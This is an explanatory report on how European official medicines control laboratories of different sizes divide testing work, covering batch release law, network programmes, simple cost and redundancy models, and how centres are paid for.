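# How European medicines control laboratories of unequal size divide testing work

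## What official medicines control laboratories do

An official medicines control laboratory (OMCL, or control laboratory) is a public laboratory that tests medicines independently of their manufacturers. Almost every state in the European Union has at least one.

Small states have difficulty testing the full range of medicines they use. Their pharmacies, hospitals and vets stock thousands of products, including tablets, insulins, vaccines, clotting factors and injections for cattle, which need very different tests. The instrument that measures the active ingredient in a tablet will not show whether a vaccine still works. Denmark's control laboratory is well equipped and has a chemical and a biological team, but the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026) reports that it had the equivalent of 32 full-time staff in 2025. A staff of that size could not be expected to master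 every technique for every product. Over three decades, European states have therefore built a system in which their laboratories test on one another's behalf.

### A second check on the manufacturer

An official medicines control laboratory is a public institution that carries out official tests of medicines and related materials for the competent authorities, independently of manufacturers and licence holders and demonstrably free of conflicts of interest. This formal definition appears in *Chargenprüfung als wesentliche Säule der Versorgung mit sicheren und wirksamen Impfstoffen* (Sediri-Schön, Lange and colleagues, 2022), an article on vaccine testing at Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. National authorities set up and nominate the laboratories (Milne, 2025, *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*). Denmark's laboratory is part of the medicines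 agency, which also houses the inspectors. Austria's belongs to a separate public agency but works exclusively for the federal medicines regulator, according to AGES's *Austrian Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL)*.

A manufacturer must test every batch of a medicine against the specification in its marketing authorisation, the licence to sell it. A control laboratory selects some products and runs some of the tests. The Danish Medicines Agency says it cannot check every control point every time. It uses a database that scores products on factors including how long ago its laboratory last examined them, how much of each people use, and complaints from patients and doctors. In 2025 the laboratory called in 229 finished products. Staff usually check appearance, physical properties such as hardness, the amount of active ingredient, and impurities, but in some cases they review only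 the label and paperwork.

That year 61.8% of the Danish controls ended with some objection. Most objections concerned labelling, followed by documentation, and none came from the laboratory analysis of an authorised medicine. Knowing that a public laboratory may test their products still gives manufacturers a reason to stay within the specification, and the defects this prevents cannot be counted in an annual report. The laboratory also tested six suspected illegal products and found undeclared active ingredients in four.

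Vaccines and medicines made from blood get closer attention. Before a batch goes on sale, a state may require a control laboratory to test it and review the manufacturer's production and test records, a process called official batch release. The manufacturer still runs a much longer list of tests, as Sediri-Schön and colleagues point out, and the laboratory repeats only those that European guidelines specify for the product. For a COVID-19 vaccine based on mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein, the guideline listed four tests: appearance, identity, potency, and whether the RNA was intact. The laboratory usually tests a batch while the manufacturer is still testing it, so that the second check does not delay supply.

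### Products and techniques

Chemical medicines are tablets and capsules whose active ingredient is a small molecule. Laboratories test them mainly by chromatography. The analyst dissolves the sample and pumps it through a column whose packing holds some substances back longer than others, so they leave at different times. A detector records a peak for each substance, and the area under the peak gives the quantity. One run can show how much active ingredient a tablet contains and what impurities are in it. A mass spectrometer at the end of the column measures the mass of the molecules, so the analyst can also identify unexpected substances. The Danish laboratory screens suspected illegal products this way.

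Biological medicines come from living cells or organisms. They include monoclonal antibodies, large proteins that doctors use against cancers and inflammatory diseases. Molecules of this size vary slightly from batch to batch, and their chemical make-up does not fully show whether they work. An antibody-based assay uses an antibody that sticks to one particular target. In ELISA, the common version, an antibody carrying an enzyme binds to the target on a plastic plate, and the enzyme then colours a solution, more strongly when there is more target. A cell-based assay puts the medicine on living cells and measures whether they respond as they should.

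Austria's laboratory has been trying out a test that combines these two methods for an mRNA vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections. 鄧 and 侯 (2025) describe the steps in *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」*, their report to Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration on a meeting of the laboratories in Oslo. Analysts add the vaccine to cells in a 96-well plate and wait 24 hours while the cells make the viral protein. They then fix the cells and measure the protein by ELISA. The first six batches passed. The laboratory had not finished validating the test, and batch release did not require it.

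Vaccines are also biological medicines, but many have their own tests, some of which still use animals. The standard test for active toxin in the purified material for a tetanus vaccine is to inject five guinea pigs with the material and watch them for 21 days. An animal-free replacement took nearly ten years to develop.

Blood products include clotting factors, albumin and immunoglobulins, which are antibodies from donors. They are made from the pooled plasma of many people, so laboratories screen the pools for viral genetic material as well as testing the finished medicine. Veterinary products cover much of the same range as human medicines, from chemical medicines to vaccines.

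Some tests apply to more than one class of medicine. Injections must be nearly free of endotoxins, fragments of bacterial cell wall that cause fever even when the bacteria are dead. The older test uses an extract of horseshoe-crab blood, which clots on contact with endotoxins. A newer one uses recombinant factor C, a manufactured copy of the crab protein that starts the clotting. Norway's laboratory, which has 22 staff, runs both tests.

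Skill in one of these techniques helps little with the others. A good chromatography group keeps no cell cultures or reference vaccines and has little practice in the statistics of biological tests, whose results vary much more than chromatography results. Austria therefore divides its laboratory into two departments, one for chromatography and spectroscopy and the other for protein chemistry, coagulation, virology and immunochemistry.

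Even a familiar technique has to be adapted when a laboratory applies it to a new product. Switzerland's laboratory analyses about 800 batches of immunoglobulin a year, and it long used a colour reaction to measure their total protein. 鄧 and 侯 report that its control results drifted with the seasons, probably because of humidity in the room. The laboratory switched to a chromatographic method that uses the same kind of equipment as another test analysts already run on these products. It still had to work out a separate correction for albumin, which absorbs far less ultraviolet light than immunoglobulin, so a peak of the same size represents a different amount of protein.

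A new vaccine takes more work because the laboratory has to adopt each of the manufacturer's relevant methods and verify that it works in its own facilities. This process, called method transfer, normally takes between a year and 18 months, according to *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* (Milne et al., 2023). A laboratory that already performs cell-based assays may therefore be unable to test a particular medicine at a month's notice.

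### The network

On 26 May 1994 the European Commission and the Council of Europe decided to create a network of control laboratories. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, with many more member states. Its directorate for medicines, the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), began building the network in 1995 and is still its secretariat. EDQM coordinates the joint programmes and agrees the yearly work plan with the national authorities and the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the whole EU. The European Commission pays part of the cost.

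The General European OMCL Network has almost 70 laboratories from over 40 countries. Miquel (2025), in *Fight against the counterfeiting of medicinal products in the OMCL Network*, counted 68 in March 2025, including associate members in Canada, Australia and Singapore. Fifty-one of the laboratories are in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

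EDQM's *OMCL* describes two levels of cooperation. One consists of general activities open to every member and observer state of the convention behind the European Pharmacopoeia, Europe's collection of binding quality standards for medicines. These activities include training, quality assurance, joint market surveys, and proficiency tests, in which many laboratories test the same material and compare results. In one recent survey of alendronic acid tablets, a treatment for brittle bones, Denmark tested how quickly all six products on its market fell apart in liquid.

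The second level is open only to EU and EEA states. It covers official batch release and the testing of medicines with an authorisation valid in more than one state. Milne notes that a laboratory's participation in these programmes also depends on what it is competent to do.

Laboratories share test results and practical skills as well as helping each other with difficult samples. Those that join the coordinated programmes see far more test results than they could produce alone, according to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)*. In spring 2025, Portugal's laboratory in Lisbon gave a four-day course on cell-based potency tests for monoclonal antibodies. It had seven participants, which suggests that demanding techniques spread slowly through a network of this size.

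### Who tests what

The way a medicine was authorised largely determines who tests it. A centrally authorised medicine is assessed through the European Medicines Agency and has one authorisation valid across the EU. Since the product is the same everywhere, one test can serve every state, and the agency draws up a common list of products to test each year with advice from the laboratories. The 2023 list had 38 human medicines, six veterinary medicines and one active ingredient, according to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*.

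Many more medicines reach the market through the mutual recognition or decentralised procedure, in which one state leads the assessment and others accept it. The laboratories coordinate their testing of these medicines through a shared database of planned and finished tests. In 2023, they completed roughly 1,300 testing projects on such medicines, and 28 laboratories issued reports. At least one result was outside the specification in 3.4% of the projects. A medicine authorised in only one state remains mainly that state's responsibility.

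Official batch release depends on the type of product rather than its route to market, and it involves larger volumes. In 2023 the laboratories evaluated about 11,900 final batches of human vaccines and blood-derived medicines and screened about 12,460 plasma pools. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1,300 projects, because a widely used vaccine is counted again for every batch, but they do show that the routine workload is concentrated in batch release. A state that required batch release and did all of it alone would need its specialists to work on it all year. EU states can share the work because they must accept one another's batch certificates.

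Within these programmes, laboratories can divide the work by product class, by technique or by individual product. Dividing it by product class can leave a whole class to a few laboratories, or to one. For example, a laboratory in Denmark was the last in the network to test radiopharmaceuticals, which are medicines that contain a radioactive substance. It stopped on 1 January 2025 because of budget limits, which left no laboratory in the network testing them. The network then began planning a specialised centre, a control laboratory that tests a product class or uses a technique for other states as well as its own.

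When laboratories divide work by technique, each stays responsible for its medicines but sends out the tests it cannot run. The network keeps an inventory of what each member can do, so that a laboratory without the equipment can find one that has it. When laboratories divide work by individual product, two of them may have much the same skills, and one takes on a particular medicine because it has already set up the manufacturer's methods. Vaccine testing is often divided this way. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut took on mRNA and adenovirus COVID-19 vaccines, and the batches it released could go to the whole EU.

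Divisions by class, technique and product overlap in practice, since a cell-based test for one vaccine falls under all three. The difference matters most for the skills a state keeps. A state that sends away a whole class may lose the skill to test it, whereas one that sends away a single product keeps staff with the underlying skill and could take the work back after a method transfer.

Some states in this exchange, like Denmark and Austria, have a broad laboratory that tests both chemical and biological medicines. Others have a narrow one that covers a few product classes or techniques, and they rely on laboratories abroad for the rest. Malta is the only EU state with no laboratory in the network. Even a broad laboratory may not cover every class. Only 11 laboratories belonged to the network's working group for gene therapies in 2023, and a broad laboratory like Denmark's can still stop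 testing a class. A large laboratory is not necessarily broad either. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, whose certificates are used across the EU, tests vaccines and biomedicines, while other German laboratories test ordinary tablets.

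## When specialising saves resources and when it fails

A laboratory pays to keep a test available even in a year when no samples arrive, because analysts have to stay in practice, instruments need servicing, and reference materials expire. If ten states all keep the same rarely used method, each pays these costs. A few specialised centres could do the same work for much less, provided that the other states can rely on them.

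### The division of labour and its limits

Adam Smith, in *Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave three reasons why workers who divide a job produce more. They become more skilled, they lose less time switching tasks, and they get machines that let one person do the work of many. An analyst who runs a cell-based assay every week has the same advantages over one who runs it twice a year and has to revive the cell culture each time.

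A specialist also needs enough customers. In a later chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith imagined a nail-maker in the remote Scottish Highlands who could make 300,000 nails a year but could not sell even 1,000, one day's work. Country smiths therefore did every kind of ironwork. A laboratory that serves only a small state is in much the same position, and testing for other states gives it a bigger market. Cheap transport also enlarges the market. Smith reckoned that a ship with six or eight men could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as fifty waggons with a hundred men and four hundred horses. Garicano (2009) supports his view with modern evidence from law firms, finding that the share of lawyers working in firms specialised in one field rises with the size of the market.

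In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) accepted that market size limits specialisation but argued that the difficulty of coordinating specialists usually limits it sooner. Most cities have several paediatricians with similar skills, so each could specialise in a few childhood diseases. Few do, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Paediatricians do specialise in diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer.

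Becker and Murphy write each team member's net output as B(H, n) − C(n), where n is the number of specialists, H is the general knowledge available, B is the benefit of specialising and C is the cost of coordination. Both B and C rise with n, and the best team size is where one more specialist would add as much to the cost as to the benefit. More knowledge raises the benefit of adding specialists, so specialisation should increase as products become more complicated. This fits the fact that most control laboratories can test tablets but few can test gene therapies.

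States may not achieve the gains that the theory describes. Becker and Murphy assume that teams reach the efficient size, which they defend as a good approximation for competitive markets. National laboratories do not compete in that way, so no rival will drive out a state that keeps too many methods.

### A simple cost model

If N states each maintain a method at a fixed yearly cost F, together they spend N × F. If k centres maintain the method for everyone, and each state pays t for shipping and coordination, the total is k × F + N × t.

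Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states (N) share two testing centres (k). Each laboratory or centre needs 30 staff-weeks of fixed work a year (F), and sharing adds 3 staff-weeks of coordination per state (t). Ten separate laboratories would use 300 staff-weeks a year, while two centres would use 90, with 60 for fixed work and 30 for coordination. The saving disappears when t reaches F × (1 − k/N), which here is 24 staff-weeks, eight times the assumed figure.

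The margin is narrower in a small group. If three states share two centres, they use 69 staff-weeks instead of 90, and the saving disappears at a t of 10. The margin also shrinks as samples become more frequent. If each sample sent abroad takes half a staff-week of packing, paperwork and correspondence, a t of 3 covers six samples a year. A state that sends 48 would do just as well keeping the method itself. Sharing is therefore most useful for tests that each state needs only occasionally.

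Sharing work can save resources on very common tests as well as rare ones. Official batch release, for example, involves thousands of batches a year. When a batch is sold in ten states that all accept one certificate, one laboratory tests it instead of ten. This saving grows with volume, but the model omits it because it leaves out the labour of testing each sample, on the assumption that somebody has to do it wherever the sample goes.

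### What a second centre buys

On cost alone, one centre is best, but a second provides cover if the first stops working, for instance after a fire or the departure of a key analyst. If each centre is out of action with probability p and the two fail independently, both are out at the same time with probability p². With p at 5%, a single centre is unavailable for about 18 days a year, and two centres are unavailable together for less than one day. This agrees with the network's advice to use two laboratories.

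On these assumptions, a state is safer sharing two centres than relying on its own laboratory, which would also be out 5% of the time. But when both centres are out, all ten states lose the test at once. Each centre also needs enough spare capacity to take on the other's work. At least one is out nearly 10% of the time, and if each can handle only half the samples, a backlog will build up whenever that happens.

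The bigger problem is assuming that centres fail independently. Two centres that buy a reagent from the same supplier will both stop when the supplier runs out. Engineers who study nuclear power plants have long faced this problem, because a plant's backup pumps and generators often share a design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), includes a simple correction called the beta factor model. It divides failures into an independent share and a share, β, that disables every unit at once. If each of two centres fails with probability p, the probability of losing both is roughly ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p.

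If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the result is 0.70% instead of 0.25%. The table continues the same invented example.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost in staff-weeks | Chance that a state has no working test, if failures are independent | The same chance, if one failure in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate laboratories | 300 | 5% | 5% |
| One centre | 60 | 5% | 5% |
| Two centres | 90 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
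| Three centres | 120 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

The second centre is worth having in either case. The third reduces the risk only slightly when some failures are shared, because adding similar centres cannot bring it below β × p, or 0.5%. The same 30 staff-weeks would probably be better spent on a stock of reagents, a second supplier or a different method.

Even different methods may share a part. In 1998 the Sequoyah nuclear plant had both electric and turbine-driven pumps, and pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing.

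### Shared reagents and surges in demand

Influenza vaccine testing can stop when a shared reagent is unavailable. The standard potency test needs an antiserum and a reference antigen that match the strain in the vaccine. Minor (2015) notes in *Assaying the Potency of Influenza Vaccines* that laboratories need updated reagents regularly, often every year. A small group of Essential Regulatory Laboratories calibrates these reagents for the whole world. Calibration takes two to three months, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, a review of the lessons of the 2009 pandemic.

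In 2009 several laboratories had trouble with the same step in making the antiserum, because the viral protein broke down unexpectedly. The British institute NIBSC produced enough and supplied the other laboratories and the manufacturers without much delay. The laboratories shared a weakness in their method, but one expert centre was able to solve the problem for everybody.

The makers of a more recent vaccine against H5 bird flu recount in *The Road to Readiness* that the matching reagents were not yet available when they produced their first batches. Reagents existed for a related strain, but regulators would not accept them. The company went ahead at its own risk, using other methods until the matching reagents were available. A second centre would not have helped, since it would have needed the same reagents.

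A surge in demand can have this effect even when there are many suppliers. Several companies make pipette tips, but testing during the COVID-19 pandemic used up the entire US supply, according to *Laboratory Response to Pandemic Threats*. *Uncoupling Molecular Testing for SARS-CoV-2 From International Supply Chains* reports that New Zealand at one point had as little as five days' worth of testing reagents. Hospital laboratories also ran short of supplies for routine tests unrelated to COVID-19, according to the *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022*. These laboratories tested patients and used far more material than a medicines laboratory does. But medicines laboratories use many of the same consumables, so a value of p estimated from ordinary years will be too low for a pandemic.

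### Who pays for the centres

A state can benefit from a centre without contributing to it, which economists call free riding. If a laboratory in one country finds a defective batch, every country where the medicine is sold is safer, whether or not it helped pay for the test.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out what happens when states share a good of this kind. Each state contributes until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that state alone, ignoring the benefit to the others. As a result, the group ends up with too little of the good, and the members that value it most pay a disproportionate share.

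Suppose a method takes 30 staff-weeks a year and is worth 35 staff-weeks to one large state and 10 to each of nine small ones. The large state will supply all the staff time, and the small ones will contribute nothing. If the method is worth only 25 to the large state, no state will supply the time, although the method is worth 115 to the group. This is especially likely to happen with a backup centre, because it adds less for each state than the first centre did.

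Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO. In 1964, members with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of national income on defence, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.49) and the sample had only 14 members. Portugal, one of the poorest, spent the second-highest percentage. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so part of its spending served its own purposes. Such private benefits reduce free riding, and *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later versions of the theory that include them explicitly. A state that hosts a centre also gets private benefits, such as trained staff and quick answers to its own questions.

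The obvious remedy is to charge fees. When NATO members paid for common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, the pattern reversed, and smaller economies paid a larger share of their income than larger ones. Olson and Zeckhauser attribute much of this to the percentages, but they concede that many of the small members also had the facilities in their own territory.

A fee per sample is simple, but it does not reliably cover the cost of staying ready to test. If the two centres in the example receive 60 samples a year, a fee worth one staff-week per sample covers their fixed costs. In a year with 20 samples, they recover only a third of those costs. The fee also gives a state with a tight budget a reason to test less. A yearly subscription avoids both problems. Each of the ten states would pay the equivalent of six staff-weeks, plus three for coordination, instead of 30 for a method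 of its own.

States can also contribute in kind instead of paying money. In *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1967) suggested that the United States might provide NATO's missiles, Britain its navy and Turkey its infantry. Laboratories could similarly test different classes of products for one another, although a state without a laboratory has no testing to offer in return.

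Neither solution removes free riding altogether. A centre can refuse to test samples from a state that does not subscribe, but it cannot stop that state from benefiting when a defective batch is withdrawn everywhere. Setting the right price is also difficult. A natural rule is for each state to pay the others whatever their work is worth to it, but Olson and Zeckhauser point out that this leads to too much production. A state that does more work itself earns more from the others and also owes them less, because it needs their work less.

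### Whose samples come first

A specialist centre belongs to a national government, which may want its own samples tested first in a shortage. Adam Smith described a similar problem on the Danube. Whoever held the lower river could block the traffic, so he thought the river was much less useful to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary than it would have been if one of them had owned its whole course to the Black Sea.

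Suppose a centre can test 100 batches a month and usually receives 80, of which 30 come from its own state. Demand then doubles in every state, to 160 batches in total. If the centre tests all 60 batches from its own state first, it can test only 40 of the 100 from abroad. The foreign states then get 40% of the testing they need, whereas equal treatment would have given every state about 63%.

A written agreement can reserve capacity for each state and set a deadline for results. It should also require a centre that withdraws to give enough notice for another laboratory to complete a method transfer. Without such terms, the centre could raise its fees, because a state that has given up its own method is in a weak bargaining position. Becker and Murphy count this problem, known as hold-up, among the costs of coordination, which they say depend on whether the parties trust each other and whether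 anyone enforces their contracts.

A government that breaks a testing agreement in an emergency may have to pay compensation later, but that will not get a vaccine tested in time. An agreement also cannot protect against every political change, as the loss of the UK laboratory after Brexit showed. Reserving capacity at two centres in different countries protects better than a strict contract with one, but it costs more.

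### Keeping the skill to judge results

A state that sends its samples abroad still has to decide which products to test, what to test them for, and what to do about a borderline result. Staff usually learn to make these decisions by doing the tests. An analyst who has seen control results drift with room humidity knows to ask about humidity when another laboratory reports an odd value.

Becker and Murphy observe that modern expertise brings some "ignorance about what other people do". In their example, a paediatrician is useful because she knows enough about many diseases to recognise when a child needs a specialist. They also note that some economists take law degrees, which makes it easier to combine the two fields. Fewer health economists take medical degrees, because those cost much more.

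A small state can do the equivalent by keeping a core of staff who understand the tests without running all of them. If this takes each of the ten states another five staff-weeks per method, the total in the example rises from 90 to 140 staff-weeks, still less than half of 300. The same staff can cover several related methods, so the actual figure may be lower.

It is much less clear how long such people keep their judgement once they stop working at the bench. Courses and visits to the centre would help, and so would running one method from each family of techniques, such as one cell-based and one antibody-based assay, in their own laboratory. But the laboratory would again bear the full fixed cost of each method, and one with a handful of staff could run only a few. Olson and Zeckhauser accepted that states sometimes have good reason to prefer self-sufficiency to the gains from specialising.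 A state that could no longer tell whether a centre's results were sound would have such a reason, even if the centre were cheap and had never failed.

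## The rules for sharing tests between countries

A state's obligation to accept a foreign laboratory's result depends on the medicine. EU law requires states to accept results for batches of vaccines or blood products. For a tablet authorised in several states, there is only a set of principles that the heads of the national medicines agencies endorsed in 2009.

### One batch, one test, one certificate

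Article 114 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's code on human medicines, allows a state to require a company to submit samples of every batch of certain medicines to a control laboratory before selling it. These are medicines made from blood and four groups of vaccines and other immunological products: live vaccines, products for infants and other groups at risk, products for public immunisation programmes, and new products during a transitional period. A state may not require the test if another state has already examined the batch and found that it meets the approved specification. Milne, who works at EDQM, summarises the system as one batch, one test and one certificate.

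EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024) sets out the steps for sharing tests. Suppose a company makes a vaccine in France and wants to sell a batch in Austria, Ireland and Italy, all of which require official batch release. The company sends samples, with its production and test records, to one laboratory, for example Austria's. The laboratory has 60 days to review the records and run the tests in the guideline. If the batch passes, Austria issues a certificate in a format all the states use. The company sends copies to Ireland and Italy and can start selling there unless they object within seven working days.

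Ireland and Italy are not allowed to run their own release tests on that batch or ask the company for its records. They may still test samples from the market later, so a state that doubts a certificate can check the product, but by then patients may already be receiving it. A state can also ask the laboratories that release the product to run extra tests for a time, for instance after a critical inspection report or a change of factory.

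The 2001 wording has one exception, only for vaccines and other immunological products. A state has to accept another state's result only for a batch "manufactured in another Member State", so it can insist on testing vaccine that a company both makes and sells on its territory. According to the procedure, the home laboratory would normally test such a batch, but the state may accept a foreign certificate.

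A company that can choose where to send its samples could look for a lenient laboratory. Common guidelines limit what it could gain, because they specify the same tests everywhere. When a batch fails, the laboratory also alerts the other laboratories and authorities through a confidential system. If a company withdraws a batch that is doing badly before testing is finished, the batch may not formally count as a failure, but the laboratory must still report the withdrawal so that the company cannot submit the same batch elsewhere. These alerts would do less to stop a company from moving all its business to a laboratory it found easier to deal with. The main protection against this is that the laboratories work to a common quality standard and outside assessors check them regularly.

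Recognition extends beyond the EU and EEA to Switzerland and Israel. According to EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)*, the agreement with Switzerland covers vaccines and blood products, and the one with Israel covers only human vaccines.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU pharmaceutical law on 25 November 2026. The new directive enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026). It repeals the 2001 directive (InfoEUROPA, *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano*, 2026).

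Under the final compromise text published in February by the Council of the EU (2026), states can still choose whether to require batch release, but they must still recognise another state's declaration of conformity. The text drops the words about batches manufactured in another state, so a country with a vaccine factory would lose its legal ground for retesting a domestically made batch that a foreign laboratory had already released.

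The compromise text also halves the time limit to 30 days and allows an extension to 60 if the laboratory needs it. A laboratory running a 21-day animal test would have nine days left for everything else, and it would need the extension to repeat the test. Tighter deadlines will probably favour laboratories that run a method every week over those that have to set it up again for an occasional batch.

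Companies must make reasonable efforts to send samples when they begin their own tests, which makes the existing practice of parallel testing a legal expectation. Early samples give the laboratory more than 30 days, because the 30-day period starts only when it has both the samples and the records of the company's tests. If the company's tests take six weeks, a laboratory that receives samples when they begin has about ten weeks.

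### How a laboratory takes on a product

A certificate requires a laboratory that can run the tests, and preparing a laboratory to do so takes much longer than testing a batch. In December 2025, Milne described the process at a conference on replacing animal tests.

The company first has to find a suitable laboratory. EDQM identifies candidates from its databases and network contacts, and sends manufacturers a list on request. It advises them to ask the laboratories directly as well, because it cannot guarantee that the list reflects each laboratory's current competence and capacity. For COVID-19, EDQM surveyed the laboratories before any vaccine was ready and published the answers in its *Overview of OMCL Testing Capabilities with Reference to Potential COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020).

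EDQM recommends that the company and the laboratory start working together at least a year before the company applies for authorisation. This lets the laboratory comment on the test while the company is still developing it, and leaves time for method transfer. If a laboratory first heard of a vaccine when regulators approved it, the first batches could wait a long time for a certificate.

The company then supplies its written procedures, the critical reagents and the reference material against which analysts compare their results. It also forecasts when production will begin and how many batches it will make each year, so that the laboratory can plan its staffing. Milne favours joint meetings between the company and all the laboratories involved, so that they can learn from one another's difficulties. The Council of the EU's compromise text would add some legal backing by letting officials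 demand essential reagents along with samples for independent testing.

The next step is to transfer the method from the company to the laboratory. The company has already validated the test, meaning it has shown that the test measures the right property accurately and consistently enough for its purpose. The laboratory only verifies that its own analysts and instruments can get sound results with it. Milne stresses that the laboratory should not validate the company's method again. If the new method replaces an animal test, the laboratory does not need to repeat the animal test either. A laboratory that develops its own method does have to validate it, which may involve some comparison with the old method.

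Verification saves a lot of work but narrows what the official test can detect. A laboratory using the company's method, reagents and reference material can still find a bad batch or a mistake by the company's analysts. It is much less likely to notice an error in the method, because its results would contain the same error.

If the batch release network has no guideline for the type of product, EDQM and experts from several laboratories write one, which the network's members have to approve. A state can therefore influence how others test a vaccine even if its own laboratory never tests it.

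### The advice to use two laboratories

EDQM repeatedly advises companies to work with more than one laboratory. Milne emphasises using at least two for each product. The EDQM procedure tells companies to send each batch to only one laboratory but recommends that they deal regularly with more than one, to provide backup. EDQM's guidance for applicants asks them to seriously consider naming two laboratories to reduce the risk of a shortage.

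None of this is binding. A company that wants a second laboratory has to support another method transfer, and the laboratory has to train staff for a test that may bring it few batches. The second laboratory also has to stay in practice, because one that has not run the test since setting it up three years ago would be a poor substitute. This is presumably why the procedure recommends regular contact.

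The two laboratories can start at different times. Milne suggests that one may set up the method first and then help to train the other. At least one is then likely to be ready when the company needs its first certificate, and the second avoids some of the first one's mistakes. But the product has no backup laboratory until the second has finished. The second may also learn the first one's bad habits, making the two more likely to fail together.

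### Centrally authorised medicines

Once a centrally authorised medicine is on the market, laboratories volunteer to test it if it falls within their competence. EDQM coordinates the work, and the company does not choose the laboratory.

The European Commission can suspend, change or revoke a central authorisation, so a bad test result can lead to one decision for the whole EU. States therefore have little reason to dispute one another's results for centrally authorised medicines. For other medicines, each national authority decides about the authorisation it granted.

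Central authorisation does not exempt a vaccine or blood product from batch release. The Commission, the two European medicines bodies and the laboratories have agreed on a separate procedure for its batches, which EDQM describes as similar to the arrangements for other vaccines and blood products.

Members volunteer for the testing, so the programme can cover only products that at least one of them is able to test. When Denmark's laboratory stopped testing radiopharmaceuticals, for example, no other member could offer to take them on.

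### The principles of 2009

When medicines are authorised in several states, each laboratory decides for itself which to test, so two laboratories may test the same product. If each has time for 50 products and ten appear on both lists, they cover only 90 between them. If they accept each other's results, they can test ten others instead of the duplicates and cover 100.

In July 2008 the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), which brings together the directors of the national regulators, decided to set up a group to deal with this. HMA's *Working Group on Product Testing (WGPT)* lists the group's aims as making better use of testing resources, directing tests towards the riskiest products, and increasing the number of states that saved money through the shared programme. The group also took on improving EDQM's database for these medicines. Recognising other laboratories' results is of little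 use unless a laboratory can find them before it starts its own test.

The group first met in April 2009, led by the head of the French agency. At a meeting in Uppsala that October, the agency heads endorsed the group's document on mutual recognition of control results and supported choosing products by risk. The laboratories received the principles at their annual meeting in May 2010 and were given the task of putting them into practice.

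An endorsement of this kind commits regulators to one another but does not have the force of a directive. A state that repeated a neighbour's test on a tablet would waste effort but would not breach any rule comparable to Article 114. HMA also states that the national laboratories and inspectorates, not the working group, are responsible for drawing up lists of products to test.

States with no laboratory, or with a laboratory staff of five, had the most to gain but little part in drafting the principles. The experts came from twelve countries, of which only Slovenia had fewer than four million people. This does not show that the principles favour large states, since a small state can use a result from the database as easily as a large one.

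The network has since added mutual recognition of tests within the EU to its own rules. EDQM lists it first among the network's goals, and the terms of reference for members now have an annex on it. The table compares the three programmes.

| | Official batch release | Centrally authorised medicines | Medicines authorised in several states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | Each state decides whether to require release of a product | The European Medicines Agency, with advice from laboratories | National laboratories |
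| How a laboratory gets the work | The company approaches it | It volunteers, and EDQM coordinates | It makes its own plan and shares it through the database |
| Why one result can serve many states | EU law requires recognition | One authorisation covers all the states | The agency heads endorsed recognition in 2009 |

### Who pays

Companies may have to pay for batch release. Under the EDQM procedure, the 60 days begin when the laboratory has the samples, the records "and the fees, where required". The procedure doesn't set the fees, so each country appears to decide whether to charge and how much. Companies also provide the samples and, for a new method, the reagents and reference materials.

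Charging the company avoids much of the free riding that Olson and Zeckhauser described. If Austria releases a batch for sale in Ireland, the manufacturer can pay for the work, so Austrian taxpayers need not subsidise Irish patients. But a laboratory paid per batch earns nothing during method transfer and loses the income if the company moves elsewhere. Depending on fees also gives the laboratory a financial reason to please its customers, even though it has to be free of conflicts of interest. A fixed public budget would reduce that pressure but make the laboratory more vulnerable to cuts.

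It is harder to establish who pays for testing medicines already on the market. Under the Council of the EU's compromise text, each state must give its medicines authority enough money for the staff and other resources that the directive's tasks require. This does not require a state that relies on foreign results to help fund the laboratories that produced them. Neither HMA's account of the 2009 initiative nor EDQM's description of the network mentions payments between states, though HMA's account does mention savings.

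Individual laboratories may still charge one another under private agreements. But without a common rule on charging, the only pressure on a state that contributes little comes from other laboratories being able to see its test record in the database.

### No rule allocates specialisms

The published rules do not assign product classes or techniques to particular laboratories. Article 111 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* allows an authority to ask a control laboratory, or another laboratory designated for the purpose, to test samples, and does not require the authority to have its own laboratory. Under the batch release procedure, a company can send its samples to any control laboratory in the EU or EEA that is able to do the work. The network's terms of reference have eight annexes, on subjects such as membership, recognition and voting, and none of their titles mentions specialisation.

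Specialised centres nevertheless exist, and Milne calls their use critical to the network's success. They seem to develop from earlier decisions about staff and equipment, and from companies' preference for laboratories with experience of a type of product. The exception for domestically produced vaccines also gives some work to the country where they are made, even if its laboratory is not the most skilled.

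This freedom makes the system adaptable. A laboratory can start testing gene therapies without permission, and a company can add a second laboratory without a vote. But nobody has to fill a gap, and the published rules do not require a laboratory that gives up a specialism to wait until another has learned it.

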